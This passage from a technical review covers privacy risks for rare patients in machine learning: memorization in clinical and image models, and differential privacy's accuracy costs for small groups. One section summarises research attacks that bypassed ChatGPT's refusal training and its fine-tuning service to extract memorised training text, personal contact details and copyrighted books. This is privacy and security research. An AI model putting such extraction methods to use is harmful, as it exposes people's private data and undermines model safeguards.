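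Age is the only demographic fact EHRMamba2 uses, so the test could change only that. In the two cases presented in detail, hepatitis C and alcohol abuse, the predictions stayed similar at nearby ages, which suggests the model had learned general patterns. But the test can be wrong in both directions. Age is a real risk factor for many conditions, so a prediction may change with age for good medical reasons. A model that recognizes a patient from an unusual set of laboratory results may still recognize them when the age changes.

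Another test used embeddings, the lists of numbers that the model uses internally to represent a patient. A classifier trained on these lists to predict the sensitive diagnoses did little better than chance, with AUCs between 0.50 and 0.57, and giving it some of the training patients' data didn't help. But the same model reached AUCs of 0.67 to 0.75 when it generated records from prompts of the same length, so the embeddings probably contain information that the classifier didn't extract.

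### Small groups in the health-record tests

Tonekaboni and colleagues separately tested patients who had a diagnosis or procedure code that occurs only once in the training data, prompting the model with each patient's age and that code. For two codes, the model assigned a high probability to a sensitive condition, sedative dependence in one case and a mild manic episode in the other. Both codes practically name the condition, so the model could have made the connection without memorizing any patient. The researchers call the cases concerning but did not show that the model had memorized the patients.

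Another test covered patients over 85, who make up about 5% of the dataset, and found no memorized cases. The model flagged none of these patients for any sensitive condition at any prompt length. Its AUCs for them were between 0.47 and 0.57, so it was poor at predicting these diagnoses in very old people. That protects them from this kind of inference, but it also suggests that the model is less useful for them.

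In MIT News' *MIT scientists investigate memorization risk in the age of clinical AI*, the researchers say that patients with unique conditions are especially vulnerable because they are easy to pick out. Their argument is about what happens after a leak, when a unique diagnosis can identify the patient. They did not find in their tests that such patients' data leaks more often.

Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, says in the same article that an attacker who needs a dozen dated laboratory results to extract anything poses very little risk, because someone with that much data hardly needs the model. As with membership inference, this reasoning holds only if the stolen data already include the diagnosis.

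### Patient scans in synthetic images

Hospitals that cannot share real scans sometimes hope to share artificial ones instead. Dar, Seyfarth and colleagues (2024), in *Unconditional Latent Diffusion Models Memorize Patient Imaging Data*, tested whether artificial scans are new. They trained diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into images, on four medical collections, then generated as many images from each model as it had training scans.

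They then trained a second network to recognize altered versions of the same scan, such as rotated or flipped copies, and used it to compare every training scan with the synthetic images. To set a threshold, they measured how similar each training scan was to its closest real scan in a separate validation set and took the 95th percentile. They counted a training scan as memorized if its similarity to its closest synthetic image was above that threshold. The table shows the results for models built with MONAI, a medical imaging toolkit.

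| Collection | Training scans | Training scans memorized | Synthetic images that were copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary CT | 242 | 40.5% | 83.1% |
| Knee MRI | 904 | 48.2% | 87.4% |
| Brain MRI | 1,000 | 30.8% | 51.0% |
| X-ray | 10,000 | 32.6% | 54.5% |

Across all the diffusion models that Dar and colleagues trained, their check flagged an average of 37.2% of training scans as memorized and 68.7% of synthetic images as copies. Some of these are false alarms, but the same check flagged only 2.2% of brain scans and 5.9% of X-rays that the models had never trained on, far too few to explain the main result.

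Two radiologists each graded 50 of the X-ray copies. Each rejected six and judged most of the rest to be copies with small structural differences, typically missing small vessels or foreign objects. A copy can therefore preserve a patient's general anatomy but lose an unusual detail.

Training on more data lowered the average person's risk but didn't reduce the number of people exposed. When the X-ray collection grew from 5,000 to 20,000 scans and the model saw each scan equally often, the memorized share fell from about 54% to 18%, but the number of memorized scans rose from about 2,700 to 3,500. Randomly flipping and rotating the scans during training worked better and cut the memorized share of the 10,000 X-rays from 32.6% to 5.6%.

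Dar and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that unique or rare scans are more likely to be memorized, because a model that sees only a few examples of a kind may store each one individually.

Dombrowski and Kainz (2026), in *A Data-Interventional Framework for Auditing Privacy and Fairness in Generative Medical Imaging*, came closer to a test by planting a rare feature, such as a small grey circle, in a training image and training a diffusion model on the collection. One classifier then searched the generated images for the feature, and another checked whether the rest of the image matched the original patient's. In their example, an attacker knows that a patient once swallowed a ring, generates many X-rays, keeps those that show a ring, and gets back the patient's own X-ray.

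Dombrowski and Kainz found that their models never drew the ring in new, invented patients, though in principle a model could learn it as a separate feature. The models either reproduced the whole training image, including the ring, or lost the ring altogether, depending largely on the size of the collection. Dombrowski and Kainz generated 50,000 images from each model and compared the number of copies with the number expected if the model reproduced every training image equally often.

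| Training images | Copies expected | Copies found |
|---|---|---|
| 546 | 92 | 57 |
| 1,080 | 46 | 52 |
| 4,708 | 11 | 2 |
| 11,959 | 4 | 0 |
| 13,940 | 4 | 0 |
| 78,468 | 0.6 | 0 |

The switch came at around 5,000 images. The last row is weak evidence, because even a model that copied every image equally often would probably have produced no copies of this one. The images were also only 28 pixels on each side, so the threshold may be quite different for full-size scans.

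Many image generators also accept a request, such as a diagnosis or a short report. Dombrowski and Kainz measured how unusual a request is by its surprisal, $I(c)=-\log_2 p(c)$, where $p(c)$ is the share of training images with the label $c$. A label on half of the images has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a label on one image in a thousand has about 10 bits. The models were more likely to reproduce training images when a request had high surprisal, and they tended to suppress rare features when it had low surprisal, even features that occurred repeatedly in the training data.

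For a patient with a rare disease, the privacy risk depends on how someone prompts the generator. A request for ordinary chest X-rays may never reproduce that patient's scan, while a request that names the disease leaves the model few training images to draw on. This may partly explain why earlier studies of diffusion models disagreed about whether typical or isolated images are memorized first.

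### Extraction from chatbots

Developers train commercial chatbots to refuse many requests, including requests for their training data. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*, Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how well this training protects the data. They counted a passage as memorized if at least 50 tokens, or about 38 words, matched text in a nine-terabyte collection from the web. This method misses training data that was never on the public web, so their rates are lower limits.

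ChatGPT looked safe under ordinary prompting. Only 0.02% of the tokens produced by GPT-3.5, the model behind it at the time, belonged to a memorized passage, compared with at least 0.85%, about 40 times more, for a closely related model without the chatbot training. Nasr and colleagues then developed two attacks that undid this training. The first recovered more than 10,000 training examples for about $200, and an automated tool flagged a phone number or email address in about 9.5% of the outputs they examined from it. The second used the company's own service for customizing models and produced memorized text in more than 23% of attempts.

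These attacks date from late 2023 and early 2024. The first no longer works, but the general problem persisted in later models. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports tests from August and September 2025 in which copyrighted books were still at risk of extraction, although one model eventually refused to continue. Similarly, a hospital chatbot that declines to discuss individual patients may still have memorized their notes.

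Neither study asked whose data came out, so they do not show whether unusual people were more exposed.

Membership attacks on language models have had mixed results. In a review of healthcare uses, *Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models*, Aroua, Kammoun and colleagues (2026) contrast an AUC of about 0.9 on small fine-tuned models with about 0.5 on large pretrained ones. Attacks on a fine-tuned clinical model can also do little better than chance. *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models* (Nemecek, Yun and colleagues, 2025) tested an attack on Llemr, a model that answers questions about patient records, using 10,000 question-and-answer pairs from its training data and 10,000 others. The AUC was 0.54, and rewording the questions and answers did not change it. But the attack used a single cut-off for every record, an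 approach that misses exposed outliers in classifiers, and the paper reported no results for subgroups.

### Rare text and repeated text

Aroua and colleagues also write that language models memorize rare and unique sequences at much higher rates than common text, and that in medicine these sequences often correspond to rare diseases. The claim is plausible, but it conflates two meanings of "memorize", and some texts are memorized in one sense but not the other.

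One meaning of memorization is that the model can recite a passage. A model that has trained on a poem a thousand times is much more likely to recite it than one that has trained on it once. The other meaning is counterfactual memorization, which applies Feldman's score to text, usually by replacing right and wrong answers with the logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to a passage. The table uses invented probabilities, without logarithms, that a model will correctly continue a text from its opening words.

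| Text | Trained on everything | Trained without one copy | Trained without any copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poem that appears on 1,000 web pages | 95% | 95% | 0% |
| Stock sentence from discharge letters | 70% | 70% | 65% |
| Rare medical history that doctors pasted into 30 notes on one patient | 60% | 59% | 0% |
| The same history, written once | 2% | 0% | 0% |

A poem that appears many times in the training data is easy to extract, but removing any one copy makes no difference. A model can guess a stock sentence from similar letters, so reciting it exposes nobody. The dangerous case is a patient's history pasted into many notes. A test that removes one note at a time would give it a score of only 0.01, but removing everything about the patient gives 0.60. Record-level and patient-level privacy differ in the same way. People with rare and chronic diseases may be especially likely to have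 such repetitive files, because they see many doctors.

Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, show how often people mistake common text for memorized text. Computing the counterfactual score exactly means retraining models without each passage, so they used a cheaper measure that needs only the finished model:

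$$\frac{P(s\mid p)}{P(s)}$$

The numerator is the probability that the model produces the ending $s$ after its real opening $p$, and the denominator is the average probability of the same ending after thousands of unrelated openings. If the opening "The murder was committed by" is followed by "John Doe", the ratio is low because that name is a common placeholder. Across 50 passages, the ratio's correlation with the counterfactual score was 0.71, so it is a useful guide to that score but not a substitute for it.

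In the largest versions of two language models, OPT and Llama, 55% to 90% of the sequences that earlier methods would have called memorized were statistically common. The figure was about 40% even for a set of sequences that each occurred only once in the training data. A sequence can therefore be unique in the data and still be predictable, just as a patient with a rare disease can have an ordinary X-ray.

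The sequences with the highest ratios had very few matches on the web, but this is weaker evidence for the claim about rarity than it seems, because the ratio divides by how common an ending is and so favours rare endings almost by design. The passages that a model could only have learned from one person are mostly rare, but a model may retain hardly anything of most rare passages.

A rare person's text is most at risk when it is distinctive and the model has trained on it many times, either because the person's file repeats it or because the model made many passes over a small fine-tuning set. Widely copied text is at risk whatever its content. For a famous book, the harm is mainly to the copyright holder, but someone whose home address appears on hundreds of web pages faces a privacy risk even if nothing else about them is unusual.

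### Removing a rare person's data

Patients may ask a developer to remove their data from a trained model. Retraining a large language model for each request is rarely affordable, so developers turn to machine unlearning. Tiwari and colleagues argue that unlearning will largely fail when an output comes from common patterns, because the model can rebuild it from other people's text. By the same reasoning, unlearning is most likely to make a difference for rare text, where the model depends on one person's records.

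Unlearning can still be difficult for rare people. The developer has to find every note that repeats the patient's history, including those in relatives' files. Deleting those notes may also expose someone else with a similar condition, as in the privacy onion experiments.

It is also difficult to check whether unlearning worked. A method that did nothing would look successful for every patient the model had not memorized, so an average over all requests could hide complete failure for the few it had. A proper check would compare the model's behaviour on each memorized patient with that of models never trained on that patient's data. *TRAP* (2026) shows that two models trained on random halves of the data can give an unbiased estimate of the effect of including a passage. But the estimate from one pair is noisy, so it suits averages better than decisions about a single patient. There is still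 little evidence on whether unlearning works as well for minority patients as for others.

### Whether some groups are more exposed

Knolle and colleagues directly measured differences between patient groups for diagnostic classifiers, but for generative models, the claim that small groups are more exposed is still mostly inferred from classifiers and theory. The image experiments show that rare features and rare requests affect copying, but they used a planted circle rather than a real group of patients. Of the tests covered here, only those on health records included real subgroups, and they did not find more memorization in them.

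Results from classifiers could overstate or understate the risk that generators pose to rare patients. Training pushes a classifier to give the right answer for every record, including the rare ones. A generator can leave a rare patient out of everything it produces, which protects that patient from extraction but also leaves people like them out of the synthetic data. Researchers could test this by repeating the clinical audit with generators and measuring how often they reproduce each patient's data. The test would need to include rare requests, because ordinary ones alone could make the most exposed patients look safe.

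## How differential privacy protects outliers and why it costs small groups accuracy

Developers who want a differential privacy guarantee for a neural network usually train it with DP-SGD, a modified version of the ordinary training method, stochastic gradient descent. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) gave the algorithm its standard form. DP-SGD caps each record's influence on each update and adds random noise. These changes hide a patient with a rare condition, but they also make it harder for the model to recognize that condition in other patients.

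### How DP-SGD trains a network

In ordinary training, the program works through the data in small random batches. For each batch it computes a gradient, a list with one number per parameter that shows how to change the parameters to reduce the errors on those examples. The length of the gradient, called its norm, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. It measures how strongly the examples pull on the model. DP-SGD repeats the following steps, often thousands of times:

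1. Draw a random batch. Each record enters it with the same small probability $q$, such as one in a hundred.
2. Compute a separate gradient $g_i$ for every record in the batch. Ordinary training needs only their average.
3. Clip each gradient. If its norm is above a fixed limit $C$, shrink it to norm $C$ without changing its direction.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, then add random noise to every coordinate of the sum. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma C$.
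5. Divide by the expected batch size $L$ and update the parameters.
6. Add the privacy cost of this step to a running total, and stop before the total exceeds the chosen epsilon.

Steps 3 to 5 amount to one formula, in which $\theta_t$ stands for the parameters after $t$ steps and $\eta$ for the size of each step:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\frac{\eta}{L}\left(\sum_i \frac{g_i}{\max(1,\|g_i\|/C)}+\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2C^2 I)\right)$$

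With $C=1$, a gradient of (0.3, 0.4) has norm 0.5 and stays as it is. A gradient of (30, 40) has norm 50 and becomes (0.6, 0.8).

Abadi and colleagues add noise at each training step because it is easy to limit how much one record can affect a single step. They rejected the simpler approach of training normally and adding noise once, to the finished parameters, because nobody has a useful limit on how much one record can change the final parameters of a neural network. The noise would have to cover the worst conceivable case, and that much noise would ruin the model.

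Each step reveals a little about the records in its batch, and these privacy losses add up. The total stays manageable partly because each record takes part in only a fraction $q$ of the steps. The random losses from different steps also tend to cancel out, so the total grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps. Abadi and colleagues developed the moments accountant, a method of tracking the total that makes good use of both facts. For a run of 10,000 steps with each record in 1% of the batches, $\sigma=4$ and $\delta=10^{-5}$, it gives an epsilon of 1.26. The best earlier method gave 9.34 for the same run, and the improvement came entirely from a better proof.

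According to their theorem, a developer who trains for four times as many steps needs about twice as much noise to keep the same epsilon. Training until the model has learned the rare cases therefore requires more noise, which can reduce accuracy.

### Why the most unusual record gets the same guarantee

Gradients have no natural upper limit. A network that has never trained on a patient with one lung may be badly wrong about that patient's X-ray, and the resulting gradient could be a hundred times longer than a typical one. Noise just large enough to hide a typical record would not hide this one. Clipping limits each gradient's length to $C$, so removing any record changes the sum by at most $C$, and the noise is set in proportion to $C$.

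The privacy accountant calculates privacy loss as if every record's gradient had the full length $C$ in each batch it enters, so nobody has to identify the outliers in advance. Abadi and colleagues also assume a strong attacker, who has the model's parameters and may control all the other records. The guarantee therefore doesn't depend on the data containing similar records. In the privacy onion experiments, some images lost their protection when similar images were removed from the dataset, but a patient covered by a differential privacy guarantee keeps it no matter who else withdraws.

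### What epsilon allows an attacker

An attack on a record is a statistical test, and differential privacy limits how good any such test can be. As *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (2025) explains, every test must either raise many false alarms or miss many members. *That which we call private* (2019) gives the limit as a formula:

$$\text{TPR}\le e^{\varepsilon}\cdot\text{FPR}+\delta$$

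An attacker who wrongly flags one non-member per 1,000 has at most a 0.27% chance of catching a member at $\varepsilon=1$ and a 5.5% chance at $\varepsilon=4$. In the worked example of an unprotected atypical record, the attacker succeeded 46% of the time at the same false-alarm rate, so either guarantee would have prevented most of those successes. The limit is 51% at $\varepsilon=6.23$, which would not rule out that attack, and there is practically no limit at $\varepsilon=8$.

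Real attacks usually fall well short of these ceilings, partly because the guarantee has to hold even against an attacker who knows every other record. An exact total of everyone's age, for example, reveals one person's age to someone who knows all the others, but almost nothing to anyone else. *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference* (2024) constructs an algorithm for which no finite epsilon holds, even though an attacker who is uncertain about the other records can be right at most two times in three.

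In *Individual Privacy Accounting for Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Yu, Kamath and colleagues (2022) calculated an individual epsilon for each record from its gradients during private training. A record whose gradients are shorter than the clipping threshold $C$ loses less privacy than the official limit allows, and most records were well below that limit. Records that the model fitted badly had longer gradients and higher individual epsilons, so this result is less reassuring for an outlier than for a typical person.

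The groups that the model classified least accurately also had less privacy, even though everyone had the same official guarantee. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, the average epsilon was 44.2% higher for the category with the lowest test accuracy than for the category with the highest. When Yu and colleagues trained a network to classify gender from photographs of faces, the average epsilon was 35.1% higher for the racial group with the lowest accuracy than for the group with the highest.

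In an audit with actual attacks, *On the Fairness of Privacy Protection* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also found that DP-SGD narrowed the gap in exposure. It measured how exposed each handwritten digit was in the MNIST collection, using a separate cut-off for each image. The gap in attack advantage between the most and least exposed digits was 4.92 percentage points with ordinary training and 3.54 with DP-SGD. With one cut-off for all images, DP-SGD appeared to widen the gap slightly, from 2.45 to 2.63 points. As with the clinical audits, the shared cut-off hid the most exposed records and led to the wrong conclusion.

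### The digit 8 experiment

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, were the first to show that DP-SGD reduces accuracy more for some groups than for others. In their clearest test, which also used MNIST, they cut the training images of the digit 8 from 5,851 to 500 and left the other digits at about 6,000 each. They chose 8 because an ordinary network misclassified it most often, confusing it with 9 and 3, so this is a harder case than a randomly chosen digit.

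They trained a network with 431,000 parameters for 60 passes through the data in batches of 256, with a clipping limit of 1 and noise of 0.8 per coordinate. This gave $\varepsilon=6.23$. They also trained networks with only clipping or only noise to separate the two effects.

| Training | Accuracy on the digit 8 | Average gradient norm for 8s |
|---|---|---|
| Neither clipping nor noise | 97% | 12 at first, below 1 after 10 passes |
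| Clipping only | 93% | 116 at first, below 20 after 50 passes |
| Noise only | 93% | High at first, then drops quickly |
| Both (DP-SGD) | 77% | Reaches 170, still 110 after 60 passes |

Clipping alone and noise alone each lowered accuracy on the 8s by four points, while the two together lowered it by twenty. Accuracy on the 2s, the comparison digit, fell only from 99% to 98%. The researchers suggest that with noise alone, the gradients for the 8s are large enough to stand out. With clipping alone, those gradients are small but not obscured by noise, so they can still adjust parts of the network that the other digits do not use. With both, the gradients are small and the noise hides much of them.

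Adjusting the settings narrowed the accuracy gap between the two digits only a little. The gap was at least 20 points at every epsilon tested below 10, compared with under 3 points without differential privacy. Larger batches narrowed it but raised epsilon, and further training did not close it. With only 50 images of the digit 8, the private network could not learn to recognize that digit at all.

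### Three images against the noise

A random batch contains two or three 8s and about 250 other digits. After clipping, three 8s add at most 3 to the norm of the summed gradient, and the other digits add up to about 250. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.8 in each of the 431,000 coordinates, so its norm is about

$$0.8\times\sqrt{431{,}000}\approx 525$$

In any one batch, the noise is therefore longer than everything the data contribute. The model can still learn common digits because, if images of one kind keep pulling it in the same direction, their total effect grows in proportion to the number of batches, while the total noise grows only with its square root. A common digit with about 28 images per batch overtakes the noise after about $(525/28)^2\approx 350$ batches, which is less than two passes through the data. Three 8s per batch would need about $(525/3)^2\approx 30{,}600$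 batches, but the whole training run has only about 12,800.

This calculation makes the task look harder than it is, because the noise is spread over all 431,000 directions and is typically only about 0.8 per batch along any one of them. A pull of 3 that never changed direction would quickly stand out. But different 8s pull in somewhat different directions, and those directions shift as the network changes. The real difficulty is probably somewhere between these two extremes, which fits an accuracy of 77%, much worse than 97% but much better than guessing.

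Clipping also reduces the share of each update that comes from rare images. Early in ordinary training, the average gradient had a norm of 12 for the 8s and below 3 for common digits. If individual images had gradients of those sizes, the norms in a batch of 256 images would add up to about 795, and three 8s would contribute 36 of that, or 4.5%. After clipping, they contribute 3 of 256, or 1.2%.

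Clipping can also turn the update in the wrong direction. Suppose an 8 has the gradient (0, 12) and a 2 has the gradient (3, 0). Their sum is (3, 12), which mostly reflects the 8. Clipping each gradient to length 1 changes the sum to (1, 1), which reflects both equally. *Disparate Impact in Differential Privacy from Gradient Misalignment* (2022) compared networks trained on updates of the wrong length with networks trained on updates in the wrong direction. Errors in direction did more damage, and the paper identifies them as the main cause of the unequal loss of accuracy. Developers could in principle correct the length by taking larger steps, but this would not correct the direction.

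### Faces, tweets, species and Reddit users

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found similar patterns in less artificial data, though each test has complications. In one, they trained a network to classify gender from photographs, using 29,500 images of lighter-skinned people and 500 of darker-skinned people. DP-SGD reduced accuracy more for the darker-skinned group. The two sets of photographs came from different collections, which may account for some of the effect.

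They also trained a network to classify tweets as positive or negative, using 60,000 tweets in standard American English and 1,000 in African-American English. Private training reduced accuracy much more for the smaller group, at epsilons of 3.87 and 8.99. However, to make the task easy enough for private training, they had given 90% of the tweets an emoji that revealed both the sentiment and the group.

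Group size only partly explained the loss of accuracy. In a collection of 60,000 nature photographs, the private network was nearly as accurate as the ordinary one on large classes such as birds and much less accurate on small ones. But both networks did well on reptiles, even though reptiles were fairly rare.

The researchers also trained a model to predict the next word in Reddit users' posts, limiting the influence of each user's whole contribution. Compared with ordinary training, private training was less accurate for users with vocabularies of 500 to 1,000 words, about as accurate for those with larger vocabularies, and, surprisingly, much more accurate for those with very small ones. Many users in the last group posted mainly emojis and symbols. The private model did well on them because the researchers had replaced those characters with a single placeholder that is easy to predict.

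### The loss that any private method must accept

DP-SGD is only one algorithm, and a better one might treat small groups more evenly. Feldman shows that part of the cost would remain with any algorithm. The theorem uses a weak form of privacy, which protects only the label of each record, and only against an attacker who sees the model's prediction for one input. Any standard differential privacy guarantee includes this protection. Suppose that a record is the only one of its kind, and that $p$ is the probability of its most likely label given the rest of the data. Then, on average over its possible labels,

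$$\Pr[\text{the model gives the recorded label}]\le e^{\varepsilon}p+\delta$$

With ten equally likely labels, $p$ is 0.1, so a model with $\varepsilon=1$ can be right about such a record at most 27% of the time. An ordinary network would memorize the answer. Each singleton that the model gets wrong adds to its expected error on new cases, so the inequality also sets a minimum loss of accuracy. The table applies the inequality to the earlier example with 50,000 kinds following Zipf's law, 50,000 training examples and ten labels, with $\delta$ set to zero.

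| Epsilon | Highest accuracy on unpredictable singletons | Minimum loss on new cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11% | 7.1 points |
| 1 | 27% | 5.8 points |
| 1.8 | 60% | 3.2 points |
| 2.3 or more | 100% | None |

The limit matters only for labels that the other records cannot predict, and it rises quickly when the data contain a few records of the same kind. At $\varepsilon=1$, it rises from 27% for one record to 74% for two, and the theorem sets no limit for three.

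The theorem therefore cannot explain the result for the digit 8. There were 500 images of it, and epsilon was 6.23, far above the point where the theorem's limit disappears. The twenty-point loss came from how DP-SGD works, so a better private method could in principle recover some of it. No such method exists for a patient with a unique condition and a strong privacy guarantee.

Feldman also works through an example in which groups differ in size, there are ten labels, and the kinds within each group follow Zipf's law. In this example, limiting every memorization score to 0.5 reduces accuracy as much as label privacy at $\varepsilon=\ln 6$, or about 1.8.

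| Group | Kinds | Training examples | Lowest possible error | Extra error from the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger group | 5,000 | 50,000 | 1.8% | 1.5 points |
| Smaller group | 5,000 | 10,000 | 11.3% | 3.5 points |
| More varied group | 25,000 | 50,000 | 10.7% | 3.1 points |

If one model trains on both the larger and smaller groups, the same limit on memorization reduces accuracy more than twice as much for the smaller group. That group has fewer examples of each kind, so the model depends more on memorizing examples that are the only ones of their kind. The more varied group is as large as the first but loses about twice as much accuracy, because its members differ more from one another. A hospital's model could therefore lose a lot of accuracy for a group even if the hospital has many patients from it.

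In this example, the smaller group does worse mostly because it has less data. Its error is already 9.5 points higher than the larger group's before any limit on memorization, and the limit widens the gap to 11.5 points. Proportionally, the limit hurts the larger group more, raising its error by more than 80%, compared with about 30% for the smaller group. For patients, the number of additional wrong answers usually matters more than the percentage increase.

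### Group share, clipping and feature strength

Feldman's theorem covers any private algorithm, so it doesn't show which parts of DP-SGD do the damage. Xu and Chen (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, analyse DP-SGD itself on a simplified network. Each input has one patch that contains a useful feature and another that contains only background noise. Each class has a common feature and a rare one. Their upper bound on the error for a group includes a term for the cost of privacy, which up to a constant is

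$$\frac{m}{\gamma\,\Lambda\,F},\qquad \Lambda=\frac{C}{\|u\|+\sigma_p\sqrt d},\qquad F=\frac{\|u\|}{\sigma_n}$$

Here $m$ is the number of the network's filters for each class, and the other quantities separate three causes of unequal cost:

- Group share, $\gamma$, is the group's fraction of the training data. Halving it doubles the term.
- The clipping factor, $\Lambda$, falls when the group's inputs produce long gradients. It depends on the clipping limit $C$, the strength of the feature $\|u\|$, and the background noise, which has standard deviation $\sigma_p$ in each of $d$ dimensions.
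- The feature-to-noise ratio, $F$, compares the strength of the feature with the privacy noise $\sigma_n$. A faint sign of disease gives a low ratio even if many patients have it.

Clipping partly offsets the benefit of a stronger feature, because a stronger feature stands out better but also produces longer gradients. Doubling the feature's strength nearly halves the term when the background dominates, but changes it very little when the feature is already much stronger than the background.

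Xu and Chen tested the theory on artificial data with four groups. The best-placed group supplied 44% of the examples and had a feature of strength 4, while the worst-placed supplied 11% and had a feature of strength 0.5. With these settings, the formula gives a privacy term about 13 times larger for the worst-placed group. A factor of four comes from its smaller share, and a factor of 3.3 comes from feature strength and clipping together. In the experiment, groups with stronger features had lower errors, and the gaps grew as the researchers added noise. But the group with the strongest feature was also the largest, so we can't tell from this test how much group size and feature strength each contribute.

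In another test, the researchers shrank the digits in MNIST by padding the images with empty borders, which reduces the useful part of each image but not the number of images. At $\varepsilon=3$, accuracy fell from 97% with no padding to 86% with 75% padding. They report no matching figures for ordinary training, so some of the fall may come from the loss of detail in smaller digits. The private network's mistakes were mostly on badly written digits. This fits their theory that privacy noise does more harm to atypical members of a class, although ordinary networks struggle with bad handwriting too.

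The theory also covers pretraining, which many developers use to reduce the accuracy loss from differential privacy. Xu and Chen took networks trained on upright images and fine-tuned them with DP-SGD on rotated ones. For one network on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 91% without rotation, 66% at 22.5 degrees and 37% at 67.5 degrees. So public pretraining will help least with patients whose images look unlike anything in the public collection.

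These results are for a network with a single hidden layer, and most are upper bounds, which limit how large the error can be but don't give its actual size. They are better evidence that the three causes exist than of how large each would be in a hospital's model.

### When privacy does not widen the gap

Small groups do not always lose the most accuracy. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) reproduced the result on unbalanced digit data. On two census datasets, however, the ordinary model was less accurate for women, and DP-SGD at epsilons of about 3 reduced accuracy more for men. A group's size and its accuracy without privacy therefore don't reliably predict how much accuracy it will lose.

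*Neither Private Nor Fair* (2020) tested epsilons from 1.15 to 16.2 and found that fairness on two common measures got worse as the data became more unbalanced and the privacy guarantees became stricter.

*Private and Fair Machine Learning* (Demelius, Kowald and colleagues, 2025) found that the answer also depends on the measure. In its tests on six datasets at $\varepsilon=5$, private training lowered overall accuracy on all six but widened the accuracy gap between groups on only four. Those four included an unbalanced MNIST test much like the original, with about 90% of the 8s removed, and the census income data, where the earlier paper had found that men lost more.

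On employment data, differential privacy widened the gap in AUC between people with and without difficulty seeing, but not the gap in accuracy. A developer who checked only accuracy would have concluded that privacy had not hurt the smaller group more than the larger one.

Demelius and colleagues also checked whether the gap comes from poor settings, since many experiments reuse the learning rate and other settings that worked best without privacy. Tuning the settings for the private model improved overall accuracy on all six datasets. It narrowed the accuracy gap on three of them and removed the extra gap on one, but it did not help the rare digit. Testing many settings on the same patients' data also weakens their privacy protection.

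Nichani, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Privacy Always Harm Fairness?*, trace these differences to the data. They use a measure called Chernoff information, which is higher when the best possible classifier can more easily separate two classes, such as sick and healthy. If a single measurement follows a bell curve in each class, it is

$$\frac{d^2}{8(s^2+\eta^2)}$$

where $d$ is the distance between the two averages, $s^2$ is the variance within each class and $\eta^2$ is the variance of the noise added for privacy. The table applies the formula to the three pairs of groups that the researchers chose as examples.

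| Example | Group A, without noise → with noise variance 1 | Group B, without → with | Gap between groups, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise widens the gap | 5.76 → 4.93 | 4.50 → 1.05 | 1.26 → 3.88 |
| Noise nearly closes the gap | 0.42 → 0.38 | 11.52 → 0.68 | 11.10 → 0.30 |
| Noise narrows the gap slowly | 5.23 → 2.20 | 0.35 → 0.09 | 4.89 → 2.10 |

Noise reduces accuracy most for a group whose classes are close together but tightly clustered, because a little noise makes them overlap. The accuracy gap between groups widened in the first example, where that group was already harder to classify, and nearly closed in the second, where it was easier to classify.

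Both groups become harder to classify in all three examples, so a narrower gap does not mean better predictions for either group. The researchers also find cases where noise gives a smaller gap at the same overall accuracy, which they call free fairness. But the second example nearly closes the gap mainly by making predictions much worse for the group that had been easy to classify, which a hospital would have little reason to want.

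On the census income data, adding noise for privacy left the gap between men and women almost unchanged, so it did not make the model less fair. On a test that used pairs of MNIST digits as groups, the gap shrank.

Nichani and colleagues did not use DP-SGD, which probably explains much of the contrast with Demelius and colleagues' result on the same income data. They added noise to the inputs, clipped nothing, and gave each group its own classifier, so a large group's data could not outweigh a small group's in a shared model. Their theory also assumes plenty of data. Their results show that noise by itself need not widen the gap, but they are weak evidence about how DP-SGD affects patients with a rare disease, because much of the difficulty there is that each batch contains so few of them.

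## The accuracy cost measured in clinical models

Tests of private training on patient data have produced very different results. In 2020, a team in Toronto found that training with DP-SGD left a chest X-ray model no better than guessing. In 2024, a team in Germany reported a chest X-ray model trained with DP-SGD that was nearly as good as an ordinary one. Both teams had more than 100,000 X-rays, and the main difference appears to be what the networks had learned before private training began. That is encouraging for common conditions, but patients whose diseases hardly appear in any earlier training data may not benefit.

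### Large losses in 2020

*Chasing Your Long Tails* (Suriyakumar, Papernot and colleagues, 2020) tested DP-SGD on 112,120 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), labelled with 14 findings, and on records of 21,877 intensive care stays. The intensive care models used data from the first 24 hours of each stay to predict whether the patient would die there, stay more than three days or need drugs to raise their blood pressure. The table gives diagnostic AUCs, with epsilon in brackets.

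| Task | Model | No privacy | Very weak guarantee | Strong guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, average of 14 findings | Large image network | 0.84 | 0.51 (174,000) | 0.49 (0.84) |
| Death in intensive care | Logistic regression | 0.82 | 0.76 (350,000) | 0.60 (3.54) |
| Death in intensive care | Neural network | 0.79 | 0.59 (159,000) | 0.53 (2.65) |
| Stay of more than three days | Logistic regression | 0.69 | 0.66 (350,000) | 0.60 (3.54) |
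| Blood pressure drugs | Logistic regression | 0.90 | 0.87 (16 million) | 0.77 (0.94) |

Among the intensive care tasks, accuracy fell most when few patients had the outcome. Fewer than one in ten patients died, and the AUC for predicting death fell by 0.22 with logistic regression. Roughly half the patients stayed more than three days, and the AUC for that task fell by 0.09.

Only about 0.3% of the X-rays show a hernia, but the ordinary network detected hernias better than any other finding, with an AUC of 0.98. With private training, no finding had an AUC above 0.54. Since the private network did little better than chance on both common and rare findings, the experiment can't show whether private training reduces accuracy more for rare ones.

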